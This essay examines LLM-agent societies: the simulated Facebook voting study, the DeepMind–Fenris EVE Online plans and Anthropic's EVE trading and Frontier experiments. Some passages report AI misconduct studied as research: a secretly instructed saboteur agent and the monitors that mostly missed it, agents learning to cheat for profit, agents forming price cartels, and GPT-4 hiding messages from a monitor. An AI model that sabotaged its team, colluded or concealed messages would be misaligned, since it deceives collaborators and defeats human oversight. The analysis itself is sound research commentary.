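The strongest case for simulated people is the Stanford re-run of the 2010 Facebook experiment, because the original, with 61 million users, provides a real result to compare with. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) placed 20,000 agents in a network copied from Twitter. Another AI model assigned each agent a political stance and a tendency to vote. One agent was a 28-year-old repair worker who leaned slightly left and rarely voted. Over 30 simulated days, agents read posts, liked or answered them, and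 rated their chance of voting from 0 to 4, then voted or stayed at home on election day.

Some agents saw only an appeal to vote. Others saw a social message that added how many users planned to vote and which of the people they followed were among them. A control group saw neither message. The researchers repeated the simulation five times. As on Facebook, the social message clearly raised turnout, while the plain appeal had no significant effect in three of the five repetitions. Some of the effect spread to agents that had not received the message, as it had among Facebook users.

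The direct effect of the social message was 3.9 percentage points in the simulation, ten times the 0.39 points measured on Facebook. The simulation understated the effect on friends. Each vote that the message produced directly led to about 0.4 more through friends in the simulation, compared with about 4.7 on Facebook. A campaigner who relied on the simulation would have concluded that most of the extra votes came from reaching people directly, but on Facebook more than four-fifths came through friends.

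In *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over* (Kwok 2025), Shirani offers plausible explanations for the tenfold gap. The agents gave their full attention to every message, while a person may see a friend's post about a football match and forget the election. Seeing one's wife vote also matters more than seeing a stranger vote. Some of the gap may instead be due to differences in how the two experiments were run. Facebook users saw one message on election day, whereas the agents could see theirs for weeks. The agents' message also began "VOTE OR BE SILENCED!", which is stronger than a reminder with a link to a polling place.

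The agents might also have got the direction right because the result was in their models' training data. The Facebook study appeared in 2012 and became famous, and all the agents ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is more than a decade newer. Shirani and Bayati do not test what the models had already learned. Even an agent that did not recognise the experiment could have drawn on the idea that people vote when their friends do, which is common in ordinary writing. The instructions also told agents that they were more likely to engage with posts their contacts had engaged with. That applied to likes and replies, not votes, but it made the agents attentive to their friends from the start.

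The models could have been copying the published result and still got the sizes wrong, because each agent decided only its own vote and could not see the total. Even a model that had learned the published figure of 0.39 points could only make its agent more likely to vote when friends did, and 20,000 such agents would produce an effect in the right direction but of arbitrary size. Agents that reasoned like unusually attentive people would produce the same pattern, so the result can't distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could test this better by simulating an experiment whose results nobody has published yet, preferably one where most people would guess wrong.

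### Whether simulated people can replace real ones

Defenders of simulation reply that it is cheap, repeatable and harmless. They have a good case on the last point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes simulated studies of inflammatory messages, hurricanes and a universal basic income, which would be unethical or impractical to test on real people.

Repeating a simulation shows how much its results vary by chance, information that the published figures for Emergence AI's towns lack. But repetition can't correct an error that every run shares. All five of Shirani and Bayati's repetitions showed the social message working, but on average they overstated its direct effect tenfold. Fifty repetitions would have made the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

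Much of the dispute is about what simulations are for. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats them as a source of hypotheses and as pre-tests, not as substitutes for field experiments. Bayati similarly suggests that researchers could run thousands of virtual experiments and then check the promising ones in reality. This is sensible if missing a discovery does little harm. But if a simulation understates how behaviour spreads between friends, ideas that depend on this spread will tend to look unpromising, and nobody will test them in reality.

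Some companies sell simulated people as a replacement for surveys. James He, co-founder of the London company Artificial Societies, told Shaastra that his team can put digital replicas of investors from eight countries into a hypothetical crisis and see how they react. He concedes that the models learned from the internet, where people treat each other differently than in person, and that data on some populations are missing. To compensate, his system guides the group instead of letting the agents settle matters among themselves. This may improve a forecast of opinion, but it would defeat the purpose of studying a community, which is to find out what its members settle among themselves.

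Simulated people are also likely to be less reliable for studying mixed communities. Models' training data includes a great deal about elections and shopping, but little about people who have shared a town or a market with AI agents for months, because hardly anyone has done it. A simulated person's reactions to AI neighbours would probably draw heavily on science fiction and opinion columns.

Project Sid is a small example of what a test with only agents can miss. Its agents had formed friendships, taken up trades and paid their taxes. When Altera let the public onto the servers, the agents often ignored visitors' requests. Robert Yang, who led the project, told Science Focus that an agent would say it wanted to do its own thing, then run away. The company concluded that people didn't want such a product and moved on to software for spreadsheets.

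## Google DeepMind and Fenris Creations: the EVE Online programme

Google DeepMind and Fenris Creations plan to follow the same order as Altera, which built its society of agents first and let people in afterwards. Their agents begin in a copy of EVE Online that has no players. If the plan holds, agents will later live among people in a second game, EVE Frontier.

### Life in EVE Online

EVE Online sets its players no goal. They mostly try to develop their characters and get rich (Mein-MMO, *Legendäre MMO-Entwickler starten dauerhaften Playtest ihres neuen SciFi-Shooters*, 2026). Players have registered more than 24 million accounts since 2003, though far fewer people play at any one time. All players share one world (a "single shard") instead of being split across parallel servers, so a war in one region can raise prices in another.

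Players produce and sell most goods. One player might mine ore and sell it for ISK, the game's currency. Another buys the ore and builds a ship, and a third buys the ship and loses it in a battle. The loss is permanent, so wars create work for miners and builders.

Players also form corporations, which resemble companies and can own shared stockpiles. Corporations join alliances that hold territory and, according to Dutchcowboys, sometimes fight for months over valuable regions. Betrayal, espionage and economic sabotage have long been part of the game, and the studio's rules allow most of this. A spy can join a corporation, spend months earning its directors' trust, then empty its stockpiles and leave. The studio will not normally return the victims' property. The rules do forbid some cheating, such as breaking into someone's account.

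Players elect the Council of Stellar Management, which advises the developers but cannot overrule them. The studio publishes monthly economic reports on production, trade and destruction, so outsiders can follow the economy without special access. In PocketGamer.biz's *In the Hot Seat* (2026), Hilmar Pétursson, the head of Fenris, points to about 5,200 papers on Google Scholar that refer to EVE, though many may mention it only in passing. Like the Pardus logs, EVE's long record could provide a baseline from before any AI agents arrive.

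### EVE Frontier, where players write some of the rules

EVE Frontier is a separate, unfinished survival game set in the same fictional universe as EVE Online. Its players can program structures called Smart Assemblies. For example, a gate's owner might write a rule that opens it to allies and charges everyone else a toll. Players write these rules as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run automatically when their conditions are met. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single computer can alter it undetected. Frontier uses a public blockchain called Sui, but in September 2026 it was still on Sui's testnet, a trial network for software in development.

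Outsiders can add features to Frontier without asking the studio. Garratt (2026), in *For all humanity*, reports that a recent programming contest attracted 800 participants, who submitted 128 projects. People in the laboratory experiments had no say in their groups' rules, so this openness could make Frontier useful for studying mixed communities. In Frontier, an AI agent could own a gate and set the toll. People would then have to pay, find another route or write a rule of their own to shut the agent out. Moufarek and Bolton give a different reason for DeepMind's interest in programmable structures: agents would have to adapt when the game's mechanics change.

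Pétursson intends to keep EVE Online's economy closed but let Frontier's players trade game currency for real money in the open. He says that people were selling ISK on eBay the day EVE Online opened, and the studio has had to manage a black market ever since. As in EverQuest II, real money would raise the stakes for players, but an agent's mistakes could then cost people money. In 2025 the studio, then called CCP Games, hired a central bank economist, Stefán Þórarinsson, as its head of economy. It also announced public updates on Frontier's economic policy, starting with monetary policy and inflation (CCP Games, 2025).

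### The agreement and its three stages

In May 2026, the studio's managers bought it back from its Korean owner, Pearl Abyss, for $120 million and renamed it Fenris Creations. Google took a minority stake. Engadget's *Google just bought a stake in the maker of Eve Online* reports that Pétursson put the investment "in the millions" of dollars, but PocketGamer.biz reports that the companies did not disclose the terms. The law firm Ashurst, which advised Google, had separate teams work on the investment and on DeepMind's research agreement with Fenris. Pétursson and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had first discussed an "AlphaEve" in early 2017, when Pétursson considered it far from feasible.

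Moufarek and Bolton's post of 21 August 2026 sets out three stages. The last would include EVE Vanguard, a shooter that Fenris is developing in the same universe.

| Stage | World | People present | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offline instance of EVE Online | None | Develop and test agents in a safe sandbox |
| 2 | EVE Frontier | Its players | Study how people and agents can coexist |
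| 3 | EVE Online and EVE Vanguard, only if capabilities are mature | Their players | Enrich human play |

DeepMind runs the offline instance on a local server, and the research does not touch the public one, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio*. The Office of the President of Iceland's *Artificial intelligence, virtual worlds and human society* (2026) calls the offline instance a "specially designed version" of the game, so it may differ from the one players know. Engadget wrote that DeepMind would begin by studying player behaviour on isolated servers, which conflicts with DeepMind's own account that the offline instance is separate from live players.

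No stage puts people and agents together in a copied world. The copy has no people in it, and Fenris Creations (2026) says in a press release that researchers will study the agents in Frontier's live world, which does have people. Frontier is also single-shard, so if the price of fuel doubled after fifty agents arrived, researchers would have no second Frontier without agents to check whether the price would have doubled anyway. Fenris could run one, but neither the release nor DeepMind's post mentions such a plan.

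### Better agents or better knowledge of communities

The announcements set out two aims, to improve agents and to learn how mixed communities behave. Moufarek and Bolton want agents that can learn new skills without losing old ones, remember far more than today's models can process at once, and plan over weeks, months or even years. They also want agents that can cooperate, compete and negotiate with many others. On the second aim, Pétursson wants to "understand how humans and AI can coexist in a virtual environment".

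Progress on agents can help research on communities. An agent that forgets a treaty made the day before would be difficult for people to cooperate with, so it is reasonable to train agents before people have to share a world with them. Pétursson told Garratt that the AI needs to learn the basics of EVE first, as human players do.

In practice, though, the aims conflict. A developer wants agents to keep improving, while a researcher studying how thirty agents affect a market would rather they stayed the same throughout the trial. Otherwise, if prices settle in the third month, people may have adjusted to the agents, or the agents may have become better traders. The researcher would also have an important finding if players banded together to drive every agent out of a region, but the developer would consider the product faulty.

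The published plans mostly aim to improve agents. The offline stage can do little else because no people take part, and DeepMind's post describes even cooperation and negotiation as skills for an agent to learn. The final stage aims to improve the games. Only the stage in EVE Frontier is meant for studying coexistence, and it gets one sentence in the post.

The condition for entering the live games also favours that aim. DeepMind requires mature capabilities, but it does not say that the people in Frontier must have fared well with the agents. A capable agent could still harm other players, for example by cornering the market in a mineral that everyone needs, and better planning could make it more effective at doing so.

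The partnership has already given players one AI feature, Aura Guidance, which uses Google's Gemini model to help new pilots. It draws on questions and answers from the game's Rookie Help service. It gives advice but owns no ships and makes no deals, so it is not a member of the community. It could still change the community, because a beginner who asks the software may never meet the veteran who would have answered. Fenris could test this by giving Aura Guidance to only some beginners and checking whether they join corporations later than the rest.

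### Fenris's search for more partners

On 7 August 2026, Fenris announced that Áslaug Arna Sigurbjörnsdóttir had become its senior director for AI partnerships. She had been Iceland's minister of justice and later its minister of higher education, science and innovation. She will lead an initiative to test Fenris's "bold hypothesis" that persistent worlds such as Frontier can be a proving ground for advanced AI before it takes a larger part in everyday life. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Former Icelandic minister joins Fenris Creations to lead AI partnerships*, she said that talks had begun with leading AI laboratories besides DeepMind, academic researchers, AI safety institutes and regulators, and that Fenris planned to open the initiative more widely within months. The article does not name the other organisations, but Anthropic has since published experiments that used both games.

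Independent institutes would improve the programme, because the present partners all have an interest in its results. Google owns part of the studio, makes the agents and would help to judge them. Sigurbjörnsdóttir argues that decision-makers badly need evidence about how AI systems behave. But she says in Fenris's release that the testing ground will help its partners "make meaningful inroads with regulators", and some of those partners are companies that the regulators would oversee. The research may still be sound, but a regulator would be wise to ask for the game's logs and a say in the study's design before relying on a favourable result.

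Fenris's release describes a two-day workshop with DeepMind that week, and DeepMind's post followed two weeks later. Neither gives a result, a date for entering Frontier or a protocol. A protocol would have to state how many agents will take part, whether players will know which characters the agents control, and what the researchers will measure. In May, Pétursson told Garratt that he expected the collaboration to produce papers, but no findings from the offline instance appear to have come out by early December 2026.

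Fenris has at least tried AI pilots in Frontier. EVE Frontier's *Can A Machine Fly The Frontier?* announces a test in which they raced over 320 km. An agent in a space game needs to be able to fly, but a race doesn't test whether it can keep a bargain or share a region with people.

### Whether EVE Frontier is ready

Fenris's case for the research relies heavily on EVE Online's history. Its release describes more than two decades of trade, alliances, conflict and loss in a universe where "mistakes stay made, debts stay owed". The mixed community, however, is planned for Frontier, not EVE Online.

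Frontier has hardly any history yet. In PlayGround.ru's *Авторы EVE Frontier объяснили отказ от выхода в Steam нехваткой контента*, a community developer known as FC Jötunn concedes that the current alpha is barely a full game, with almost no tools for combat between players, hardly any advanced computer-controlled characters and too few places to explore. Thousands of people have bought access, but the studio planned to erase all progress in December for the next test cycle. For now, Frontier resets like the short-lived simulations with which Fenris had contrasted its initiative.

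Researchers could use the resets to compare cycles with agents to cycles without them. But the studio also changes the game between cycles. The December cycle adds a modular ship builder, so if trade increased, the new ships might be the reason rather than the agents. The resets may well stop when the game launches fully, which Fenris still expects in 2027, but players would then need years to build up anything like EVE Online's debts and rivalries.

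The studio has also been cutting jobs. On 5 November it announced cuts to the Frontier team as part of a review of the project's priorities and plans (Popko, *Fenris Creations confirms layoffs on EVE Frontier team*). More cuts followed on 30 November in Reykjavík, with others proposed in London. A community manager said they fell mainly on Frontier and Vanguard and left EVE Online's team "minimally affected" (Kaser, 2026, *Fenris Creations and Quantic Dream lay off staff amidst holiday season*). According to The Escapist's *EVE Online Studio Fenris Cuts Staff Again, Six Months After No-Layoffs Pledge* (2026), Fenris had promised that independence would bring no layoffs.

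In PocketGamer.biz's *Fenris Creations cuts Reykjavík team and proposes London layoffs*, a spokesperson says active development will continue on all three games. The company's statement lists 2027 plans for each game but does not mention the AI research. The cuts fell on the game that is supposed to host the mixed community, though they don't show that Fenris has abandoned the research.

There is little good evidence of what players think about the programme. In *EVE Online Layoffs as CCP/Fenris Reverts to it Pre-Acquisition Problems*, long-time EVE blogger wilhelm2451 (2026) calls it "some AI boondoggle" and sees it as one more distraction for managers who chase new ideas and then lay people off when the ideas fail. He objects to how the company spends its money, but does not discuss whether he would object to an AI agent as a trading partner or rival. One hostile blogger can't represent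 thousands of players, and Fenris could learn more by polling Frontier's players before any agents arrive and consulting EVE Online's existing elected council.

### Betrayal as a model of society and as a lesson

The rate of fraud against AI agents in EVE would be a poor forecast of the rate in an ordinary town or office. EVE permits fraud, which most societies punish, and lets a spy keep what he steals. Players who chose such a world may be quicker than other people to cheat an agent and slower to trust one. The game's rules also affect behaviour, as they did with the infected pets in World of Warcraft, and people who rob each other in EVE are responding partly to a lack of penalties.

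Fenris Creations sees the betrayal and loss in EVE as reasons to use it for the research. Agents outside games will also meet people who try to trick them, and a test among polite strangers would not show how they cope. For example, the agent Kade's clean record in Emergence AI's all-Claude town gave no indication of how it would treat an arsonist.

EVE is also less lawless in practice than its rules suggest. A corporation could not keep a shared stockpile for long if most of its members stole from it, so players have found ways to decide whom to trust without a court. People may need similar skills to deal with agents on the open internet.

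This is a good defence of EVE as a place to test agents but a weaker one of EVE as a place to train them. An agent that learns from experience gets better at whatever pays, and whether fraud pays depends on how long relationships last. In an invented example, an honest deal with a regular partner earns an agent 2 million ISK. After each deal, there is a probability q that the partner will return for another. The agent can then expect 1/(1 − q) deals in total, so honesty is worth

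2/(1 − q) million ISK.

Cheating earns 60 million at once, but the partner never returns. If q is 0.98, honesty is worth 100 million, so cheating is a mistake. If q is 0.95, honesty is worth only 40 million, and an agent that learns from its profits will learn to cheat. The two choices are worth the same when q is about 0.967.

The example leaves out reputation. If victims warn others, a cheat loses more than one partner, and an agent in a lasting world might learn that it does better by being honest. If it can return under a new name, it loses less by cheating. A reset on a known date is the worst case, because no partner will return after it and anyone willing to cheat has an advantage in the last days. Agents could therefore learn more dishonesty from Frontier's test cycles than from EVE Online, even though EVE Online has the more notorious history.

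The concern applies to DeepMind's programme. Moufarek and Bolton want systems that learn continuously from experience, and they hope to apply what they learn in games to real-world problems. They do not say in their post how they will measure an agent's success in EVE. If they measure only wealth, a well-planned theft will score as highly as honest trade. Researchers could reduce this risk by training agents elsewhere and stopping their learning before they enter the game. They could then observe how the agents respond to swindlers without rewarding the agents for swindling.

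Even then, an agent's lies would be hard to interpret. A person who bluffs at poker may be scrupulous at work, and an agent that deceives a rival corporation may likewise do so only because the game allows it. Or it may deceive anyone who obstructs its goals. To find out which, researchers would have to test the same agent in a similar situation where it could gain from deceit but the rules forbid it.

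## Anthropic's Project EVE

Anthropic has published findings from Project EVE, its research in EVE Online and EVE Frontier, which reached the press in early November 2026. Google DeepMind has announced a plan for EVE Online but no findings. The figures below come from Dutchcowboys, which reports that Anthropic sees online games as an excellent setting for studying agents that make their own decisions, because circumstances keep changing and the agents depend on other players. One experiment tested single agents as traders in a recording of EVE Online's market. In the other, four agents worked together in EVE Frontier. Dutchcowboys describes no human participants in either experiment.

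### Trading against recorded orders

Anthropic gave each agent 3 billion ISK in its replay simulator and told it to make as much profit as it could. Each agent decided what to buy and when to sell. Over nine simulated two-week periods, Claude Fable 5 earned an average return of 43%, which would raise its balance to about 4.3 billion ISK. The older Claude Opus 4.6 earned about 4%, a profit of about 120 million ISK.

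Claude did best with the simple strategy of buying goods cheaply and reselling them at a small margin, which works because some players accept a worse price to trade immediately. Suppose players can buy a certain ship part immediately for 1.08 million ISK or sell one immediately for 1 million. Claude offers a few ISK more than 1 million per part and waits until impatient sellers have sold it 100 parts, for about 100 million in total. It then lists the parts for a few ISK less than 1.08 million each and collects about 108 million from impatient buyers. If the game's fees come to 4 million, Claude makes a profit of about 4 million, or 4%.

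Nine rounds of such trades, with profits reinvested, would turn 3 billion ISK into about 4.27 billion, a gain of 42%. A return like Fable 5's therefore doesn't require unusually profitable trades, but the agent would have to turn over its whole balance about every day and a half. To do that, it would need to find enough goods that sell quickly and track dozens of prices. A single round would produce a return like Opus 4.6's, but this doesn't explain why the models differed. Opus may have traded just as often at thinner margins, or lost on some deals what it had earned on others.

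Claude was much worse at predicting which goods would become more expensive. Even the best model made a profit from such forecasts in only about half of the tests. The orders were historical, and EVE's monthly economic reports are public, so a newer model might have seen old prices in training and traded with knowledge of the future. The agents in the repeated Facebook experiment may have had the same advantage. But Claude's poor forecasts suggest that it did not remember much about EVE's old prices.

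An average over nine periods doesn't show how much the returns varied. Fable 5 would average 43% whether it earned about that much in every period or earned 10% in eight periods and 307% in the ninth. Results for each period would show the difference. They would also make the comparison between models more convincing, because a replay can give every model exactly the same market. If Fable 5 beat Opus 4.6 in all nine periods, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since a trader has only a 1 in 512 chance of beating an evenly matched rival nine times in a row.

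Even without those details, the gap between 43% and 4% is fairly good evidence that the newer agent is better at a long, repetitive commercial job with a clear score. It is weaker evidence of how much either agent would earn elsewhere. Dutchcowboys cautions that EVE's economy differs considerably from real financial markets and that the experiments took place under controlled conditions.

### Recorded traders cannot react

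If Claude topped a player's offer of 1 million ISK in a live market, the player would notice and raise his own, perhaps within minutes. The two might keep outbidding each other until neither could make a profit. In the recording, the player's offer stays where it was because he didn't change it at the time, and Claude stays first in the queue at a cost of a few ISK. Reselling at a small margin depends heavily on being first in the queue, so a replay probably overstates the profit from it. The replay may also exaggerate the gap between the models if Fable 5 relied on such trades more than Opus 4.6 did.

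Any replay simulator also needs a rule for how the agent's own trades affect prices. Dutchcowboys does not report which rule Anthropic chose, and the choice could change the results considerably. Suppose the recording contains offers of 50 parts at 1.08 million ISK each and another 50 at 1.2 million, and an agent wants 80. A crude simulator would let it buy all 80 at the lower price, for 86.4 million. A stricter one would let it buy 50 at the lower price and 30 at the higher, for 90 million. Even the stricter simulator would need assumptions about what happened next, because the recording does not show how human players would react once the cheaper parts were gone. Manufacturers might build more, or other buyers might do without.

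These errors are small while the agent trades little. An agent that buys 5 of the 1,000 parts sold in a day hardly changes the market, so the recording remains fairly accurate. But Anthropic also ran trials of about six months, in which the newest models' capital grew far more than in the two-week periods. At 43% a fortnight, an agent's money would multiply by about 105 in 13 fortnights, to roughly 314 billion ISK. An agent with that much money would soon be buying much of what was on offer, so the real market would no longer resemble the recording. The long trials are therefore better evidence of whether an agent can stick to a strategy for months than of how much it would earn.

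The problem gets worse if many agents use the same strategy. If ten agents go through ten separate copies of the recording, all ten can buy the same part from the same seller, and each will appear to earn 4%. In one shared market, only one of them gets the part, and the others have to bid more and ask less to trade at all. If competition raises the buying price to 1.02 million ISK and lowers the selling price to 1.06 million, reselling a hundred parts earns 4 million before fees, and the fees take all of it. The players who sell parts to the agents would gain 2 million ISK per hundred, and so would the players who buy from them.

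Something like this may have happened in Albion Online, a fantasy MMO in which players carry equipment through dangerous territory to sell at the Black Market. Playground.ru's *Торговые боты окончательно уничтожили экономику Черного рынка в европейском регионе Albion Online* describes a scan of prices by a streamer and the maker of a trading tool. They found dozens of deals worth more than 100,000 silver each on the American server, but none worth the risk of the journey on the European server. They blame bots that take every bargain immediately. European traders have reportedly retreated to safe towns, where they improve equipment and sell it. A recording of the old market could not have shown this reaction. The comparison suggests that bots took the bargains but doesn't prove it, since human traders with good software would also close the price gaps, and the servers may differ in other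 ways.

In the simulated markets of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), sellers run by language models undercut each other until they were selling below cost. The same paper cites a competition between vending businesses in which leading models formed price cartels instead. PlayGround.ru reports that in one RuneBench trial, blacksmiths run by Claude tried to agree secretly on what to pay for ore but mistakenly posted the terms in the public chat, where all their suppliers read them. A hundred copies of Claude in EVE's market might start a price war or form a cartel, and a replay with one agent can't show which would happen.

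Researchers could replace the recorded traders with AI ones, which do react. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates several months of coffee trading in which an agent runs each firm, and an incoming message or offer can prompt an idle agent to act again the same day. But AI traders may not react as people would. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites one finding that language models' trading only partly matches the known patterns of human investors, and another that reasoning models negotiate in more varied ways but come no closer to people's limited rationality. A more capable model would therefore not necessarily be a better stand-in for the player who lost his place in the queue.

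### Four agents building a warship

In EVE Frontier, each of four Claude agents had its own character and ship. Together they had to gather materials, build a base, defeat enemies and finally produce a large warship. The reported measures of success are how far a team got through these tasks, how long it took and whether it lost any ships.

The agents largely divided the work among themselves, so that one scouted while others gathered materials, manufactured or fought. Some materials were scarce, and certain installations worked only for their owner, so the agents could not swap jobs freely. Battles moved faster than a language model can respond, so Claude wrote programs that reacted to attacks automatically. Using these programs, one team finished the first major tasks within 12 hours without losing a ship. No team completed the warship, and the best got about halfway.

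An agent that writes such a program is partly a bot. A person who attacked its ship would be fighting a script with fixed reactions, which they might be able to trick, while a person who messaged the same character would be dealing with a language model that could change its plans. Researchers studying how players treat agents would have to record whether each player had met the script or the model.

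The teams' progress shows that four agents can coordinate for hours on a task with many steps, but it is harder to tell how much the teamwork contributed. Four agents working for 12 hours use 48 agent-hours. If one agent could do the same tasks alone in 30 hours, the team would be faster but would lose more than a third of those agent-hours to inefficiency. If one agent could not do them at all, the tasks would require a group. Trials with a single agent would distinguish these cases, and trials with four people would show whether getting halfway to a warship is a good result.

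In another version, one of the four agents had secret instructions to stop the team from completing its mission, and it damaged the team's results. The other three knew there might be a saboteur but almost never identified it, and sometimes suspected an innocent teammate. Anthropic considers this one of the project's most striking outcomes. Dutchcowboys stresses that the saboteurs were following orders, so the result is not evidence that Claude turns on its teammates of its own accord.

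The result suggests that the honest agents were too trusting. RuneBench, which uses a different game, provides a little support. According to PlayGround.ru, a Claude agent there declined to complain about a cheater because their earlier deals had been honest. But the warning makes the damage harder to estimate, because a team that suspects a saboteur may work more slowly even if it has none. To separate the effect of the warning from that of the sabotage, Anthropic would need results from teams that received the warning but had no saboteur.

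Anthropic also had separate models check the team's messages for signs of a saboteur. These monitors caught 30 to 40% of the saboteurs when Anthropic kept the risk of false accusations low. Such a monitor would be less useful in a large community than in a team of four. Suppose it catches 35% of saboteurs and wrongly accuses 5% of honest agents. In 100 teams of four with one saboteur each, it would make 35 correct accusations and 15 false ones. In a population of 10,000 agents with 100 saboteurs, it would make 35 correct accusations and 495 false ones, and people would soon ignore it. A game operator might do better, because the monitors in Project EVE could read only what agents wrote, while an operator can also see what each character did.

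### Little evidence about mixed communities

Project EVE offers almost no direct evidence about mixed communities, because the people in the trading experiment had made their decisions long before Claude arrived, and every member of the EVE Frontier teams was a Claude agent.

It does suggest where conflict might start. An agent that is good at reselling and poor at forecasting would compete mainly with players who make their money on small margins. Miners and shipbuilders might welcome it, because they would get better prices for their goods. Players' opinions of agents could then depend more on how they earn their ISK than on what they think of AI.

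Anthropic's earlier *Project Deal* involved people more directly, though in a different role, with Claude agents buying, selling and negotiating for staff at the company's San Francisco office. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part, each with a budget of $100 in gift cards. Before the trading began, Claude interviewed them about which belongings they would sell, what they wanted to buy, their preferred prices and how their agent should negotiate. One employee had allowed the agent to buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

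The employees had real possessions at stake and could be pleased or annoyed by the outcome. But their agents dealt with other agents, so a seller who disliked an offer did not have to argue with a machine about it. The participants also worked together at the company that makes Claude, which gave them unusual reasons to trust the agents and treat each other fairly. An EVE player who loses a sale to Claude would not have those reasons, and unlike the traders in Anthropic's recording, he could respond by changing his price.

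## What copied worlds could test, and how a study would be set up

A good study of a mixed community would put people and AI agents together in a world that lasts for weeks or longer. Researchers would run several copies of that world under each condition and assign each person to a copy at random. The cases described so far have some of these features, as do two 2024 trials described in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025). In those trials, groups of about five people spent ten minutes discussing the use of AI in healthcare. Some groups also had a language-model bot called Alex, which raised arguments that nobody had mentioned yet. The researchers randomly assigned whole groups to conditions.

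| Case | People | AI agents | Lasting world | Several copies | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | Yes | No | 32 days | One per price | Yes |
| AlphaStar and Cicero trials | Yes | Yes | No | No games without the AI | No |
| Chen and colleagues' tangram groups | Yes | Yes | No | One per agent share | Yes |
| Discussion-bot trials | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Project Sid's tax experiment | No | Yes | No | Four per set-up | – |
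| Emergence AI's towns | No | Yes | Up to 15 days | One published per set-up | – |
| Anthropic's trading test | Recorded only | Yes | No | Replays | – |
| Plan for EVE Frontier | Planned | Planned | Yes, with resets | None announced | None announced |

A dash means there were no people to assign. None of these projects has all five features. The discussion-bot trials come closest, lacking only a lasting world. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes a similar experiment, which began in November 2026 and compares discussions among people alone with discussions that include AI agents. The colouring puzzle also had repeated sessions, but with simple scripts instead of AI agents. Arden is the only case in the table that combined a lasting world with random assignment.

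### Six questions for a copied world

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify markets where agents trade by whether somebody designed them and by how easily events inside them affect the ordinary economy (*Virtual Agent Economies*). A copied world would be a designed market that is almost sealed. They think agents for high-risk uses may need testing in a sealed market first, but that a completely sealed one would be useless because a market has to exchange something with the outside to have any value. That objection matters less for an experiment, where only the findings have to get out. Six questions seem well suited to such a world because their answers depend on how a group develops over time.

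#### Agent share and price stability

Researchers could set up worlds of 500 members, with agents making up 0, 10, 30 or 50% of the members, and record the largest one-day fall in the price of a fixed basket of goods in each world. If prices fell further in worlds with more agents, that would suggest that agents make markets less stable. Similar falls across all the worlds would count against this.

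Hammond and colleagues warn that adding agents can cause a phase transition, an abrupt change in how a whole system behaves. The thirtieth agent caused such a change in the invented ore market. Testing only four widely spaced shares of agents could miss that point, so researchers should run a second round of worlds with more shares on either side of any sudden change. The total number of members should stay the same throughout. If researchers added 50 agents to 500 people, prices might change merely because there were more traders.

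On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes as automated traders reacted to each other faster than people could follow. According to Hammond and colleagues, later research concluded that these traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Researchers can't rerun that afternoon without the automated traders, but they could set up copies of a virtual world with and without AI agents, dump the same cargo of ore on the market in each, and see whether prices fall further in the copies with agents.

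#### Labels and trust

The same agents could carry a visible "AI" label in half of the worlds and no label in the rest. Researchers could measure trust by how often players hand over goods before the other side has paid. If players trust labelled agents less in the first week but as much as unlabelled ones by the third month, they are judging the agents by their record, and the label hardly matters in the long run. A gap that persists between agents with equally good records would mean that the label itself lowers trust.

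Everyone, including people in worlds without agents, would need the same general warning that agents may be present. *AI-human hybrid conversations* gives all its participants this warning and afterwards asks them whether they think any member of their discussion was an AI. That question would also show whether unlabelled agents had passed as people. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) points out that people may act differently if they merely suspect that machines are present, so the warning itself may affect behaviour. If everyone has had the same warning, it cannot explain a difference between worlds.

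The label given to an agent also matters. The discussion-bot team called its bot "Alex", "Alex (Moderator)", "Alex (AI Moderator)" or "Alex (AI Participant)" in different groups to separate the effect of being an AI from the effect of having authority. A study of an agent that runs a corporation in a copied world would need to separate the same two effects.

#### Personal agents and inequality

Agents could also trade and bargain for individual players. Tomašev and colleagues cite early research in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Hammond and colleagues call the wider problem "agentic inequality" and add that some people may benefit from having more agents, not just better ones.

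To test this, researchers could compare worlds where nobody has an agent, worlds where everybody has the same one, and worlds where a lottery gives half the players a strong agent and half a weak one. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient,

G = (average difference in wealth between two players) / (2 × average wealth).

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 if everyone is equally rich and close to 1 if one player in a large world owns everything. A higher G in the worlds with unequal agents than in the other two kinds would support the concern that unequal access to agents increases inequality. If G were also high where everyone had the same agent, unequal access could not be the whole explanation.

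Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same starting amount of a currency for agents, so that their agents can bid for shared resources with equal buying power. They concede that a more capable agent may still bid better. Copied worlds could test how much this matters if some kept the unequal fortunes of the live game and others started everyone with the same sum. If the owners of strong agents were far ahead within three months even in the equal worlds, equal starting money would not be enough.

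#### Collusion among agents

Sellers can keep prices high by agreement or by learning not to undercut each other. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across markets with any competition, and they take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. But station owners chose whether to use the software. With copied worlds, a lottery could instead decide whether agents or people sell an essential ship part in each world.

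The measure would be the seller's margin, which is the price of the part minus the cost of making it. Researchers would know exactly which materials the part requires, because the recipe is in the game's code. They should compare the agents' margins with those of human sellers, not with zero, since players form cartels too. Higher margins among agents would suggest collusion. If those margins fell when researchers switched off private messages between agents, the agents had probably been making agreements. If they stayed high, the agents might have learned to avoid competing without any agreement.

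Researchers would need to measure prices even if they read the agents' messages, because agents can hide information in them. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed a hidden message to another model 26% of the time without being detected by an equally capable model that was monitoring it.

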